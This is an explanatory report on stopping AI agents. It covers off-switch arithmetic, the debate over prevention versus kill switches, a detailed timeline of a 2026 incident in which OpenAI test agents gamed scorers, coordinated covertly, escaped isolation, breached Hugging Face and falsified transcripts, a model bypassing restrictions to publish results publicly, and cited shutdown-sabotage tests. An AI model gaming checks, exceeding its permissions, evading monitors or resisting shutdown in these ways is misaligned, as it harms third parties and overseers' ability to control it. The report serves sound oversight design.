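The gap between them is the value of the stop option, and it is above zero whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The paper compares it to the value of information, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good.

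They use this result to ask when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone, but an operator can use the same arithmetic to decide whether being able to stop an agent is worthwhile. Suppose, using invented figures, that running an agent is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Case | Working | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs, no stop | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
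| Stop, overseer always right | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| Stop, overseer wrong 10% of the time either way | 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 | 5 |
| Stop, overseer wrong 40% of the time either way | 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Overseer always right, half the harm comes first | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 | 4 |
| Overseer always right, all the harm comes first | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |

The ability to stop the agent is useful even when the overseer is fairly careless. It adds nothing if the overseer's error rate is 40%, and above that rate the company would do better to let the agent run.

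The value of being able to stop an agent depends just as much on stop latency, or how quickly the stop happens. In the original game, the robot waits for the person's answer before it acts, so the game describes an approval gate better than a runtime stop. With a runtime stop, some of the harm happens before the person decides, and the advantage of having an overseer shrinks as that share grows. If all the harm happens first, as when an agent deletes a database, even a perfect overseer adds no value.

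A robot also has less reason to accept a stop from an unreliable overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise describes how a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational. This is another reason to want a stop that doesn't need the model's agreement. The toddler example also raises the practical question of who should have access to the switch.

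### Should prevention come first?

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, thinks the attention to kill switches is misplaced. In an essay of 23 November 2026, quoted in Bensinger's *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI* (2026), he wrote that trust comes from engineering systems "so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them". According to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, he compares a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which is a last resort for drivers who rely on the ordinary brakes, steering and suspension to keep them safe. He wants agents to have at most the permissions of the person operating them, and often far fewer, and he wants developers to stress-test their controls and monitor their models continuously.

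Much of Garman's argument is right. A payment agent that can pay only approved suppliers, up to a fixed amount, can't do some kinds of damage, and only prevention helps against harm that happens in a single step. The option calculation also supports Garman. Suppose prevention cuts the chance of a bad run from 40% to 5%. Running the agent without a stop is then worth 9. Adding a stop with an overseer who errs 10% of the time lowers that to 8.5, because most of the runs the overseer interrupts are now good ones.

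The result changes if the rare bad run is severe. If it causes a loss of 100 instead of 10, the agent is worth 4.5 without the stop and about 8 with it. A stop is therefore still useful when prevention is good, but operators should use it less often and on stronger evidence, mainly against failures that would cause very large losses.

Garman's own account of AI models also supports having a stop. In TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026), Garman compares models to water, which finds any crack in a basement. Models push towards their objective, Garman writes, "and if the boundaries leave a gap, they'll go through it". No engineer can promise that there are no gaps, so somebody has to be able to act when a model gets through one. Garman's car analogy still includes an emergency brake, and AWS's design guidance for agents recommends an emergency switch. The disagreement is mostly about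 where companies should put their effort.

AWS also has a commercial interest in that choice, though that doesn't make Garman wrong about permissions. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) reports that about a week after the essay, AWS announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity and credentials, along with other products for governing agents.

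### Restricting the agent instead of stopping it

NHI Mgmt Group, drawing on a blog post by the software vendor Cerbos, argues that halting an agent in the middle of a regulated process can cause a second incident, because the work loses its context and people have to recover it by hand. It recommends a "dimmer switch" that reduces access in stages, from full operation to read-only, then limited tools, then no access. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises a similar concern about critical services that depend on an AI model.

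The calculation above left out the disruption caused by stopping the agent by setting the value of stopping at 0. With an overseer who errs 10% of the time, the operator stops the agent in 42% of runs. If the disruption from each stop causes a loss of 5, the expected value of running the agent with the ability to stop it falls from 5 to 2.9. If the loss is 8, the expected value falls to about 1.6, which is less than the value of 2 without that ability. A loss that large is plausible for an agent in a hospital, but far-fetched if stopping the agent only makes supplier payments an hour late.

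*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026), a talk by an Anthropic engineer, proposes setting limits before anything goes wrong. Instead of yes-or-no permissions, the agent gets a replenishing budget based on how much it does, how fast, and how easily people could reverse it. Suppose the invoice agent may pay out €20,000 an hour and each payment is €4,200. The budget would block the fifth payment without anyone having to notice a problem. At its usual rate, the agent would reach that point in less than two minutes. Knight's $2 million limit could have worked the same way if Knight had connected it to the router. However, the budget would also block the agent on an ordinary busy day, so somebody has to set it with real payment volumes in mind.

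For many faults, restricting the agent is probably a better first move than stopping it. But the operator often has to partly diagnose the fault to decide which tools are safe to leave on, and Knight's engineers got that kind of judgment wrong. Switching the agent to read-only requires less knowledge because it stops most changes whatever the cause, although an agent that is leaking data can do harm just by reading. NHI Mgmt Group calls the kill-switch model "structurally wrong" for agents inside business operations. That goes too far, because the last setting on its own dimmer is no access, and an operator who doesn't understand what is happening needs to be able to go straight to that setting.

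### Detection and false confidence

Some critics say that noticing a problem is harder than stopping the agent, and calculations of stop latency often support this, but Knight is a counterexample. The 97 unread e-mails were a failure of detection, but once the market opened, senior staff saw the abnormal position and the router still ran for about 45 minutes. They lacked an explanation, a procedure and an automatic limit. Better monitoring might have alerted them sooner, but they would still have had to decide what to do without guidance.

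A company therefore needs both, and it should decide in advance what evidence is enough to order a stop. Requiring staff to identify the cause first would bring back the delay that a runtime stop is meant to remove.

The switch may also make people careless. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single switch can shut off all AI, because powerful systems run across many computers, and that companies are building layers of defence instead. In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally. Both objections concern stopping AI everywhere at once. Halting one company's invoice agent is a much smaller task, but the company must still settle whether its own management or the software vendor can stop the agent, a question IT Brew raises.

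Suppose the company in the earlier example has an overseer who is always right and a switch that it believes always works but that fails half the time. The agent is then worth 4 instead of 6, which is still more than the 2 it is worth with no switch. Now suppose that managers, reassured by the switch, give the agent wider permissions that double the harm of a bad run without adding any benefit. The agent's value falls to 2, the same as with no switch. Managers can avoid this by setting the agent's permissions as if the switch might fail.

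## How quickly were agents stopped in the incidents of 2026?

The stop-latency examples above use invented times, but real times are available for an incident in July 2026 because the companies involved published unusually detailed accounts. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and some of the agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

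### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days at OpenAI's offices, where they and their AI tools went through about 1,300 agent transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI set the period they examined, which ended on 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the times given below for its later response.

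The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved in OpenAI's runs. Many agents with an impossible task looked for ways to fool the scorer instead. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 used a shared internal service for software packages as a message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues think they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

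The main events are below, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Where the table gives only a date, so do the accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents first use the package service to reach outside hosts |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator rights over the package service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident after the service fails |
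| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at once |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |
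| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one last version of the main model involved |

The starting point for measuring stop latency is debatable. OpenAI began the July halt almost 54 days after the unauthorised connections of 26 May, and about eight and a half days after data was first taken from Hugging Face. The second figure fits the definition of stop latency better because it starts with harm to somebody else, but it leaves out the weeks in which a halt would have prevented that harm.

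### The earlier alerts

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not mention a halt afterward.

The alert of 27 June, raised within 28 hours of the agents' gaining administrator rights, concerned a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open connections. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. ExploitGym tests hacking skill, so the staff may have taken signs of hacking as a normal part of the test. They knew a good deal within about a day, and nobody has reported that they lacked a way to stop the agents, but they decided to let the run continue two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

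The agents' traffic overloaded the package service, which failed late on 4 July. The next day responders found the administrator-level takeover, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt service was running by 01:16 on 6 July, so responders presumably stopped the agents less than five and a half hours after the incident was opened. But OpenAI let the cyber tests resume on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

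OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at that point, although responders had found it on 27 June. The main lesson of Knight Capital is that operators can halt an agent without knowing what is wrong with it. They do need to know before they restart it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

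### How the attack ended

The agents took their first data from Hugging Face early on a Saturday. Eleven and a half hours later, at 16:07, they ran their first command on its production machines. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several of its clusters (groups of linked servers). Halting them on Saturday morning would probably have limited the damage to some leaked data and credentials.

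Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July, but it didn't give the hour. If so, the agents had been in its systems for more than 40 hours before anybody noticed. According to the company's later technical timeline, the last attacker action it could recover was at 14:14 that Monday, so it seems to have needed at most about 16 hours, and perhaps far fewer, to cut the agents off after detecting them. Detection therefore took longer than cut-off. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

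Hugging Face could not stop the agents themselves, because they ran on OpenAI's machines and Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were. It could only revoke credentials, close the weaknesses the agents had used and rebuild the affected servers. It also asked Modal, a cloud computing company, to shut the agents out of a customer's test environment they had been working from.

These measures worked without the agents' cooperation, but some agents were still running afterwards. In written reasoning quoted by Wijk and colleagues, one agent attributed the refusals to an overloaded service and concluded that it should wait for the service to recover. Another considered replacing an expired token, and a third posted a notice to the message board that a Hugging Face credential no longer worked. As far as the published accounts show, none of this restored their access.

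The attack had already lost most of its strength by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because two batches that started at different times ended together and no agent had mentioned a shared deadline. They didn't examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this, and OpenAI's table of events doesn't list the stoppage. It may have been the most effective halt in the incident, but its cause is unknown and it could have been an accident. Because so many agents had already stopped, it is also hard to judge how much Hugging Face's revocations would have achieved against the full group.

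### What OpenAI shut off, and when

OpenAI got in touch with Hugging Face before it knew of its own involvement. It did so on 17 July, as a customer wanting to know whether the attack had affected its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July.)

The alert of 19 July had no obvious connection with Hugging Face either. It concerned unusual account activity around the package service, where agents in newer test runs were working. In one of those runs, agents powered by another internal model regained administrator access using material left by the earlier agents, so ending a run evidently doesn't remove everything that later agents can use.

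Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. During that time, at 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets (stored keys and passwords), including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They had full control of an underlying server by 15:59, and an agent created a new administrator account at 16:48.

OpenAI doesn't say how the delay was divided among investigating, deciding what to do, and working out how to stop the runs. The alert came at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company has its headquarters, which probably slowed the response. OpenAI is now building tools that would let responders find and halt tests by workload, agent or task, "quickly and conclusively". This suggests that the delay was partly due to not having an adequate way to stop the runs.

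Over the whole incident, though, detection accounted for about 97% of the delay. OpenAI's alert came eight days and seven hours after the first data left Hugging Face, and the stops began five and a half hours after the alert. A perfect switch would have made no difference to Hugging Face, because the attack had ended six days before OpenAI used one, but it might have kept the agents from obtaining those 956 secrets.

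The halt itself came in stages:

- **19 July:** Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs and disabling the test. OpenAI doesn't say when the last run ended.
- **20 July:** OpenAI blocked all new launches of ExploitGym, cut outbound network access for the research environment and blocked the package service there. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for the message board.
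- **23 July:** By this date, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. OpenAI also locked down the models' weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the research model and for models derived from it.
- **29 July:** OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which had been getting little use.

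The dates don't fully agree. The report's introduction dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its table of events lists responders stopping runs on the evening of 19 July. OpenAI also doesn't explain what was left to stop on 25 July if all the work had ended by 23 July.

The checkpoint is the most instructive item, even though OpenAI reports no harm from it. OpenAI took six days after the reported shutdown to find this missed version, even though it owned the machines and the models and had the whole company working on the response. An ordinary company with agents from several suppliers would have a harder search.

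### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI has since introduced new monitors that read a model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while working). It aims to have them notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes of such an alert that it is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

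If this procedure had applied on 19 July and both half-hours had been used in full, the pause would have come by 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the secrets. This assumes that OpenAI would have put the alert in its most severe category, which isn't certain.

The rule might have made more difference on 27 June, when the staff on call knew that the activity was real but saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a real alert leads to a pause by default, but again only if it is among the most severe. OpenAI was still writing its severity levels when it published the report. The triggers it is developing include unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover the message board.

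OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim warrants caution because it is OpenAI's own retrospective assessment, which Wijk and colleagues weren't asked to check. OpenAI developed the monitoring further after learning what this attack looked like, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same week. Paging the security team also wouldn't by itself have stopped the agents, as 27 June showed.

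"More than a day" may also have been too late for the Modal customer. By OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran code in that customer's environment at 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before they took anything from Hugging Face. Dubach, summarising Hugging Face's reconstruction on a personal website, gives 04:01 that day for the first recovered command with full privileges on an outside system. If both times refer to the same environment, which seems likely, the companies' records differ by more than four hours on when the agents got in.

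Chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Still, a company that relies on such a monitor to trigger a stop should keep the monitor's records where the agent can't write to them.

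### An earlier pause at OpenAI

OpenAI had already paused a different kind of use, its own staff's work with a model built to run for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong but does not date the first unwanted action, its discovery or the pause, so nobody outside the company can work out the stop latency. In the post, published on 20 July, OpenAI says it had restored limited access "several weeks" earlier.

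One episode took place during a benchmark in which models try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model being tested to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which called for a public submission on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its environment, then published the results.

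OpenAI says it closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Stopping the agent could not undo the disclosure. The harm was slight because the method was only a good idea that became public too early. If the model had published a password, an equally quick response would have been too slow.

In hindsight, the useful time to intervene was the hour before publication. Someone who glanced at the session might have seen nothing wrong, because OpenAI explains that each step of a long run can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to a result nobody would approve. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause the session so the user can decide whether to continue. It tested this by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably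 more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

In one of those minor misses, the model responded to a frozen machine by issuing a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill there. The command timed out and did nothing. If a company runs its monitor on the same machine and under the same account as the agent, a command like that could also kill the monitor.

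Going by the account, detection was the bottleneck here too, because the company's existing tests hadn't covered this behaviour. Pausing access for a small group of employees was probably easy, and nothing in the account suggests otherwise.

### What surveys say about other companies

Few companies have published anything like OpenAI's table of events, so the evidence on ordinary firms comes mostly from surveys. Companies that sell tools for controlling agents paid for most of these surveys. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, 26% of companies revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, and 5% can't identify or stop one at all. The first figure rises to 50% among companies that Okta classes as advanced in managing agents' identities, and the second rises to 18% among those it classes as "reactive".

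Okta has a commercial interest in that contrast. The answers also concern revoking access, which isn't the same as stopping an agent. A company could truthfully answer "within minutes" while its agent kept working for another hour on a token that hadn't expired.

Another survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, dealt with detection and found that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems. It drew on 418 online responses from IT and security staff in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, though the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the results. Most of these agents may be harmless experiments, but a company can't deliberately stop an agent it doesn't know it has. OpenAI's leftover checkpoint was a small example of the same problem.

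In a second survey, 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an AI agent's activity from a person's, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Aembit, which sells access management for software, commissioned the survey, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents*. The finding matters for the decision to stop an agent as well as for detection, because if an agent works under an employee's login, responders must first establish which of the two made a suspicious change.

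Companies do have some practice at revoking agents' credentials. In a survey by Akeyless, which sells credential-management software, more than 60% of organisations had revoked or replaced an agent's credentials because they suspected exposure. More than 80% also said that their developers bypass access controls, half of them regularly, so some agents probably hold credentials that the security team has no record of. Replacing a leaked key on an ordinary working day is easier than cutting off an agent that is doing damage at five on a Sunday morning. OpenAI took more than five hours to begin cutting off an agent on its own systems, so a company that expects to do it in minutes should time itself in a drill.

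## How do control frameworks word the requirement?

A company that times itself in a drill needs a written requirement to compare the result with. Many companies take theirs from a control framework, a published catalogue of safeguards that auditors and customers also use to assess a company. Several frameworks now have an entry on halting AI. Most are a single sentence, and a company can satisfy some of them without being able to stop anything quickly.

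### From principle to evidence

A framework usually has three levels, which are principles, controls and evidence. A principle states an aim, such as "AI systems must not cause harm." A control is a mechanism or procedure that serves the aim. Evidence lets an outsider confirm that the control exists and works. For the invoice agent, the principle might be safety, and the control might be a stop flag with a named person on call to set it. The evidence might be a log of the last four times somebody set the flag, with the time of the agent's final payment in each case.

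The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that a risk framework for agents has to turn high-level principles into mechanisms an organisation can enforce. It also recommends assessing how an agent plans, picks tools and changes its surroundings over a long run, because checking the final output isn't enough.

Stanford Law School's *Turning AI Governance Into Operational Infrastructure* describes one attempt to connect the levels, the AI Life Cycle Core Principles (AILCCP). The AILCCP cross-references 37 principles, 48 controls and ten life-cycle phases. Each principle has an objective, suggested controls and a list of evidence to keep, and each phase has default owners and things to measure. The article argues that a control with no link to a principle tends to become mere paperwork, because staff can't explain why they operate it and auditors can't judge whether it is sufficient.

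The chain is weaker for stopping an agent. The article defines each control by its name, domain, function and rationale, so the owner and the measurements have to come from the life-cycle phase. For the operation phase, the article's example measurements are mean time to repair, monthly alerts about drift in the system's behaviour, and how often the service meets its targets. None of these measures stop latency, so a company could repair its agents within an hour on average and still have no way to halt one in the meantime.

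Auditors check whether a control would work if everybody followed it (design effectiveness) and whether it did work throughout the period under review (operating effectiveness). In SOC 2, a common form of audit for technology suppliers, a type 1 report covers the design at a single date, and a type 2 report also covers operation over several months. If the invoice agent's harness reads the stop flag only once an hour, the control fails on design. If the harness reads the flag before every payment, but the only person who could set it left the company in March, the design is sound but the control fails on operation.

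The operation of a stop is unusually hard to audit. An auditor testing payment approvals can pick forty of the year's 20,000 invoices and check each for a signature, but a stop may not have had any real use all year. Stanford Law School's *From Principles to Practice* gives kill switches as an example of corrective controls, which act after something has gone wrong. In a year when nothing goes wrong, drills provide the only evidence that such a control operates, so the control statement should specify how often to run them.

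### Three catalogue entries

The Secure Controls Framework is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls. myctrl.tools' *AAT-29.13—Agent Kill Switch / User Control* reproduces its entry on agents, which requires mechanisms for authorised users or operators to "immediately halt or disable AI agent activity" after unexpected behaviour or harm. The trigger is well chosen because unexpected behaviour is enough, so nobody has to diagnose the fault before halting the agent. Diagnosis took up much of Knight Capital's 45 minutes.

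The rest of the wording is loose. "Halt or disable" lets a company choose either, and disabling an agent may only prevent new runs while the current one continues. The control also requires only that mechanisms exist, so a stop button that nobody has ever used would meet it. "Immediately" has no time limit or starting point. A company could count from the first harmful payment, the alert or the operator's order, which were up to fifteen minutes apart in the earlier invoice agent example.

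The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers all kinds of AI. Its item Manage 2.4 concerns mechanisms and responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes don't fit their intended use. myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4* reproduces the item with a note explaining that to supersede a system means to bypass it.

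Manage 2.4 requires more of staff than the Secure Controls Framework does. Mechanisms must be "in place and applied", and the responsible staff must understand their role, which an auditor can check by asking whoever is on the night shift. It is less strict about speed. A bank that notices a credit-scoring model drifting and replaces it over the next quarter has superseded it, so it has arguably met Manage 2.4. The trigger also depends on someone having written down the intended use, which is easy for an agent that pays invoices and much harder for a general office assistant.

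NIST's text is not binding. NIST describes the suggested actions in the companion playbook as voluntary and "neither a checklist nor set of steps" to follow in full. NIST is updating the framework and will revise the playbook afterwards.

The AILCCP calls its entry Agent Kill Switch. *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a March 2026 Stanford Law School article, describes it as an immediate stop with state capture and immutable logging (records that nobody can alter later). State capture and logging make it more useful than a bare stop, because staff who have to settle unfinished payments need to know exactly how far the agent had got.

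Requirements to save state can also conflict with the word "immediate", because a forced kill gives the harness no time to save its state. Logging each payment before sending it reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. A company that adopts the entry should therefore decide whether speed or saved state takes priority when an operator has to force a kill.

A table in Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* maps Agent Kill Switch to two primary principles, Human-Centered and Safety, and maps sandboxing to Safety and Security. It is a little odd that the kill switch is not mapped to Security, because an attacker taking control of an agent is one of the clearest reasons to use one. The mapping may determine which department pays for the control and which auditors review it.

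### Is Berkeley's shutdown a single event?

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has extended NIST's framework to agents in its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile. The profile keeps NIST's numbering, and its stop provisions are under Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* reports that the profile requires emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logging and role-based permissions for agents at Levels 4 and 5, the highest on an autonomy scale that starts at zero.

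According to Stanford Law School, the profile recommends automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a set threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards that keep agents from bypassing either. The profile also cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100.

The article mainly criticizes Berkeley for treating shutdown as an event that happens to a single entity, when an agent may have delegated tasks, distributed keys and started parallel runs. The criticism is sound as engineering, since sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them is killed.

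The article's criticism of the Berkeley profile may be unfair. It faults the profile for recommending shutdown without addressing how shutdown would still work against an agent that tries to get around it, but it also reports that the profile recommends safeguards against circumvention. Those safeguards may be too vague to build from, which would be a more reasonable complaint. The profile also combines automatic triggers with a manual fallback and, according to PPC Land, with logs and permissions, so "a single event" understates what it recommends. The evidence that the profile omits sub-agents is a critic's paraphrase, so a company choosing between the two documents should check Manage 2.4 itself.

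Stanford Law School presents the AILCCP as the better design because it combines several controls. Agent Kill Switch stops the agent. Rollback and Quarantine then reverses its changes and isolates it. Multi-Agent Protocol Security keeps compromised instructions from spreading between agents, and a Rate and Scope Limiter caps how often an agent acts, how much it spends and how much it can affect. The limiter is probably the most valuable because it works before anyone notices a problem.

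But none of the four, as the article describes them, stops a sub-agent that is already running with its own valid key. Blocking bad instructions between agents keeps a sub-agent from receiving new ones, but the sub-agent can still finish those it already has. The objection about sub-agents therefore also applies to the AILCCP, at least until someone specifies that the kill switch covers them.

Berkeley's Map 3.5 recommends checkpoints where a person reviews the agent after a certain time without supervision, after a certain number of calls to other software, or when the agent requests something outside its scope. The Stanford Law School article also objects that these checkpoints are retrospective and that agents don't work in discrete steps where a checkpoint could go. Both objections are only partly right. A checkpoint after a hundred calls does come too late to stop any of them. But the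 harness carries out tool calls one at a time or in small batches and can hold any of them, so a person can review an out-of-scope request before the harness carries it out.

The other objection is that Berkeley relies on permissions fixed in advance, although an agent's scope shifts as it works. To address this, the AILCCP includes a Safe-Action Filter, which checks each action against a list of allowed ones. Someone has to write that list in advance too, so the difference is how often the system checks it. The article's objection is reasonable here, because a permission granted at the start of a run may be wrong an hour later.

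The article compares Berkeley's profile with a framework by the article's own author, which may explain some of the severity. It still calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework on the risks of agents.

### Frameworks that set no stop duty of their own

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore Governance Framework for Agentic AI Launched* (2026) lists its four dimensions: assessing and limiting risks at the outset, making people meaningfully accountable, setting up technical controls and processes, and enabling end users to take responsibility.

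None of these headings mentions stopping an agent, though such a requirement would fit under technical controls. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents from outside suppliers. So whatever the framework's wording, a company in Singapore that can't halt a purchased agent can't pass responsibility for what the agent does to the supplier.

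ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, needs particular care because companies can be certified to it. A management system is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to govern something. Stanford Law School groups the standard with other management-system instruments and notes that organisations must work out for themselves how to trace a particular finding to its control objectives.

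Following ISO/IEC 42001 might well lead a company to adopt a runtime stop, if its risk assessment shows the need for one. The certificate would then show that the company has a process for choosing controls, but not that it can halt the invoice agent at three in the morning. Anyone who says the standard requires a stop should be able to name the clause. Stanford University lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the foundations of its security framework but still wrote a separate kill-switch requirement.

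### What security agencies ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom first published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May. It gives long lists of recommended practices. The elements of a halt requirement are scattered through the text, but the recommended practices don't include the phrase "kill switch" or a time limit.

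The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers build in points of human control, including "live monitoring and interruption during task execution". They say operators should have rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, monitors that can trigger a pause, and limits that interrupt long-running tasks. They also recommend keeping agents in enclaves where they can't write to the logs, forbidding them to change their own privileges, and testing incident response plans regularly.

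One recommendation is that agents should, by default, stop and refer the matter to a person in uncertain scenarios. If this depends on the model recognising its own uncertainty, it fails whenever the model is confidently wrong. For example, the agent that mistook Hugging Face's refusals for an overloaded service would have had no reason to refer the matter to anyone. Interruption from outside and automatic limits on permissions don't have this weakness.

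The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They warn, for example, of an attacker using a procurement agent to approve payments. By that standard, the invoice agent shouldn't pay anyone without a person's approval. Most companies that buy agents will probably ignore this advice, which is one reason to make sure the agents can be stopped reliably.

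The UK's NCSC, one of the co-authors, went further in its own interim advice of 20 August. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the central recommendation: once an incident is "detected or reported", the organisation should have a way, at any time, to "pull the plug" and stop its agents "immediately". The NCSC had earlier asked only that incident plans cover failures, misuse and loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

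Events over the summer seem to explain the firmer wording. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* mentions a government-backed assessment in July that found 19 cases, across ten test runs, of agents acting autonomously in ways that involved real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried and failed to plant malicious code in an open-source project.

The word "reported" matters because the first person to notice a faulty agent may be someone outside the company who, like Hugging Face's staff in July, doesn't know whose agent it is. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy to trace, for example by using internet addresses that an outsider can look up. Although this recommendation concerns identification, it supports the stop because an operator can't act on a report it never receives.

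Turner reports that the NCSC also wants named individuals or groups to be responsible for an agent's activity. It suggests running early experiments in office hours, when staff are available, before letting agents work at night or at weekends. The July attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's later alert both came at weekends. Infosecurity Magazine notes that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice, so a company that copies the August wording into its policies should expect to revise them.

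### A university's working version

Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* comes closer than the catalogues to wording an auditor could use. The university wrote it for its own staff, and it is separate from the law school's AILCCP. It defines a kill switch as a mechanism that lets an authorised operator immediately halt an agent's execution, "releasing all acquired permissions". The quoted phrase covers the case where an agent has stopped running but still holds its permissions.

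The university also requires that either the agent's operational owner or the information security office be able to revoke the agent's identity in a single action. Okta's manual procedure has three separate steps, so it would not meet this requirement unless the customer scripted them together.

Before an agent goes live, its deployer must have the kill switch tested and "on file". This applies to the university's three categories: agents that work for one person, agents that run internal processes, and agents that deal with the public. The list for the operating stage includes quarterly access reviews for the two larger categories, but no repeat of the test. An agent goes back to review if it gets new tools, a different model or a rewritten system prompt, and its kill switch is presumably tested again then. An agent that doesn't change could run for years without another test, even as the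 people who know how to stop it move to other jobs.

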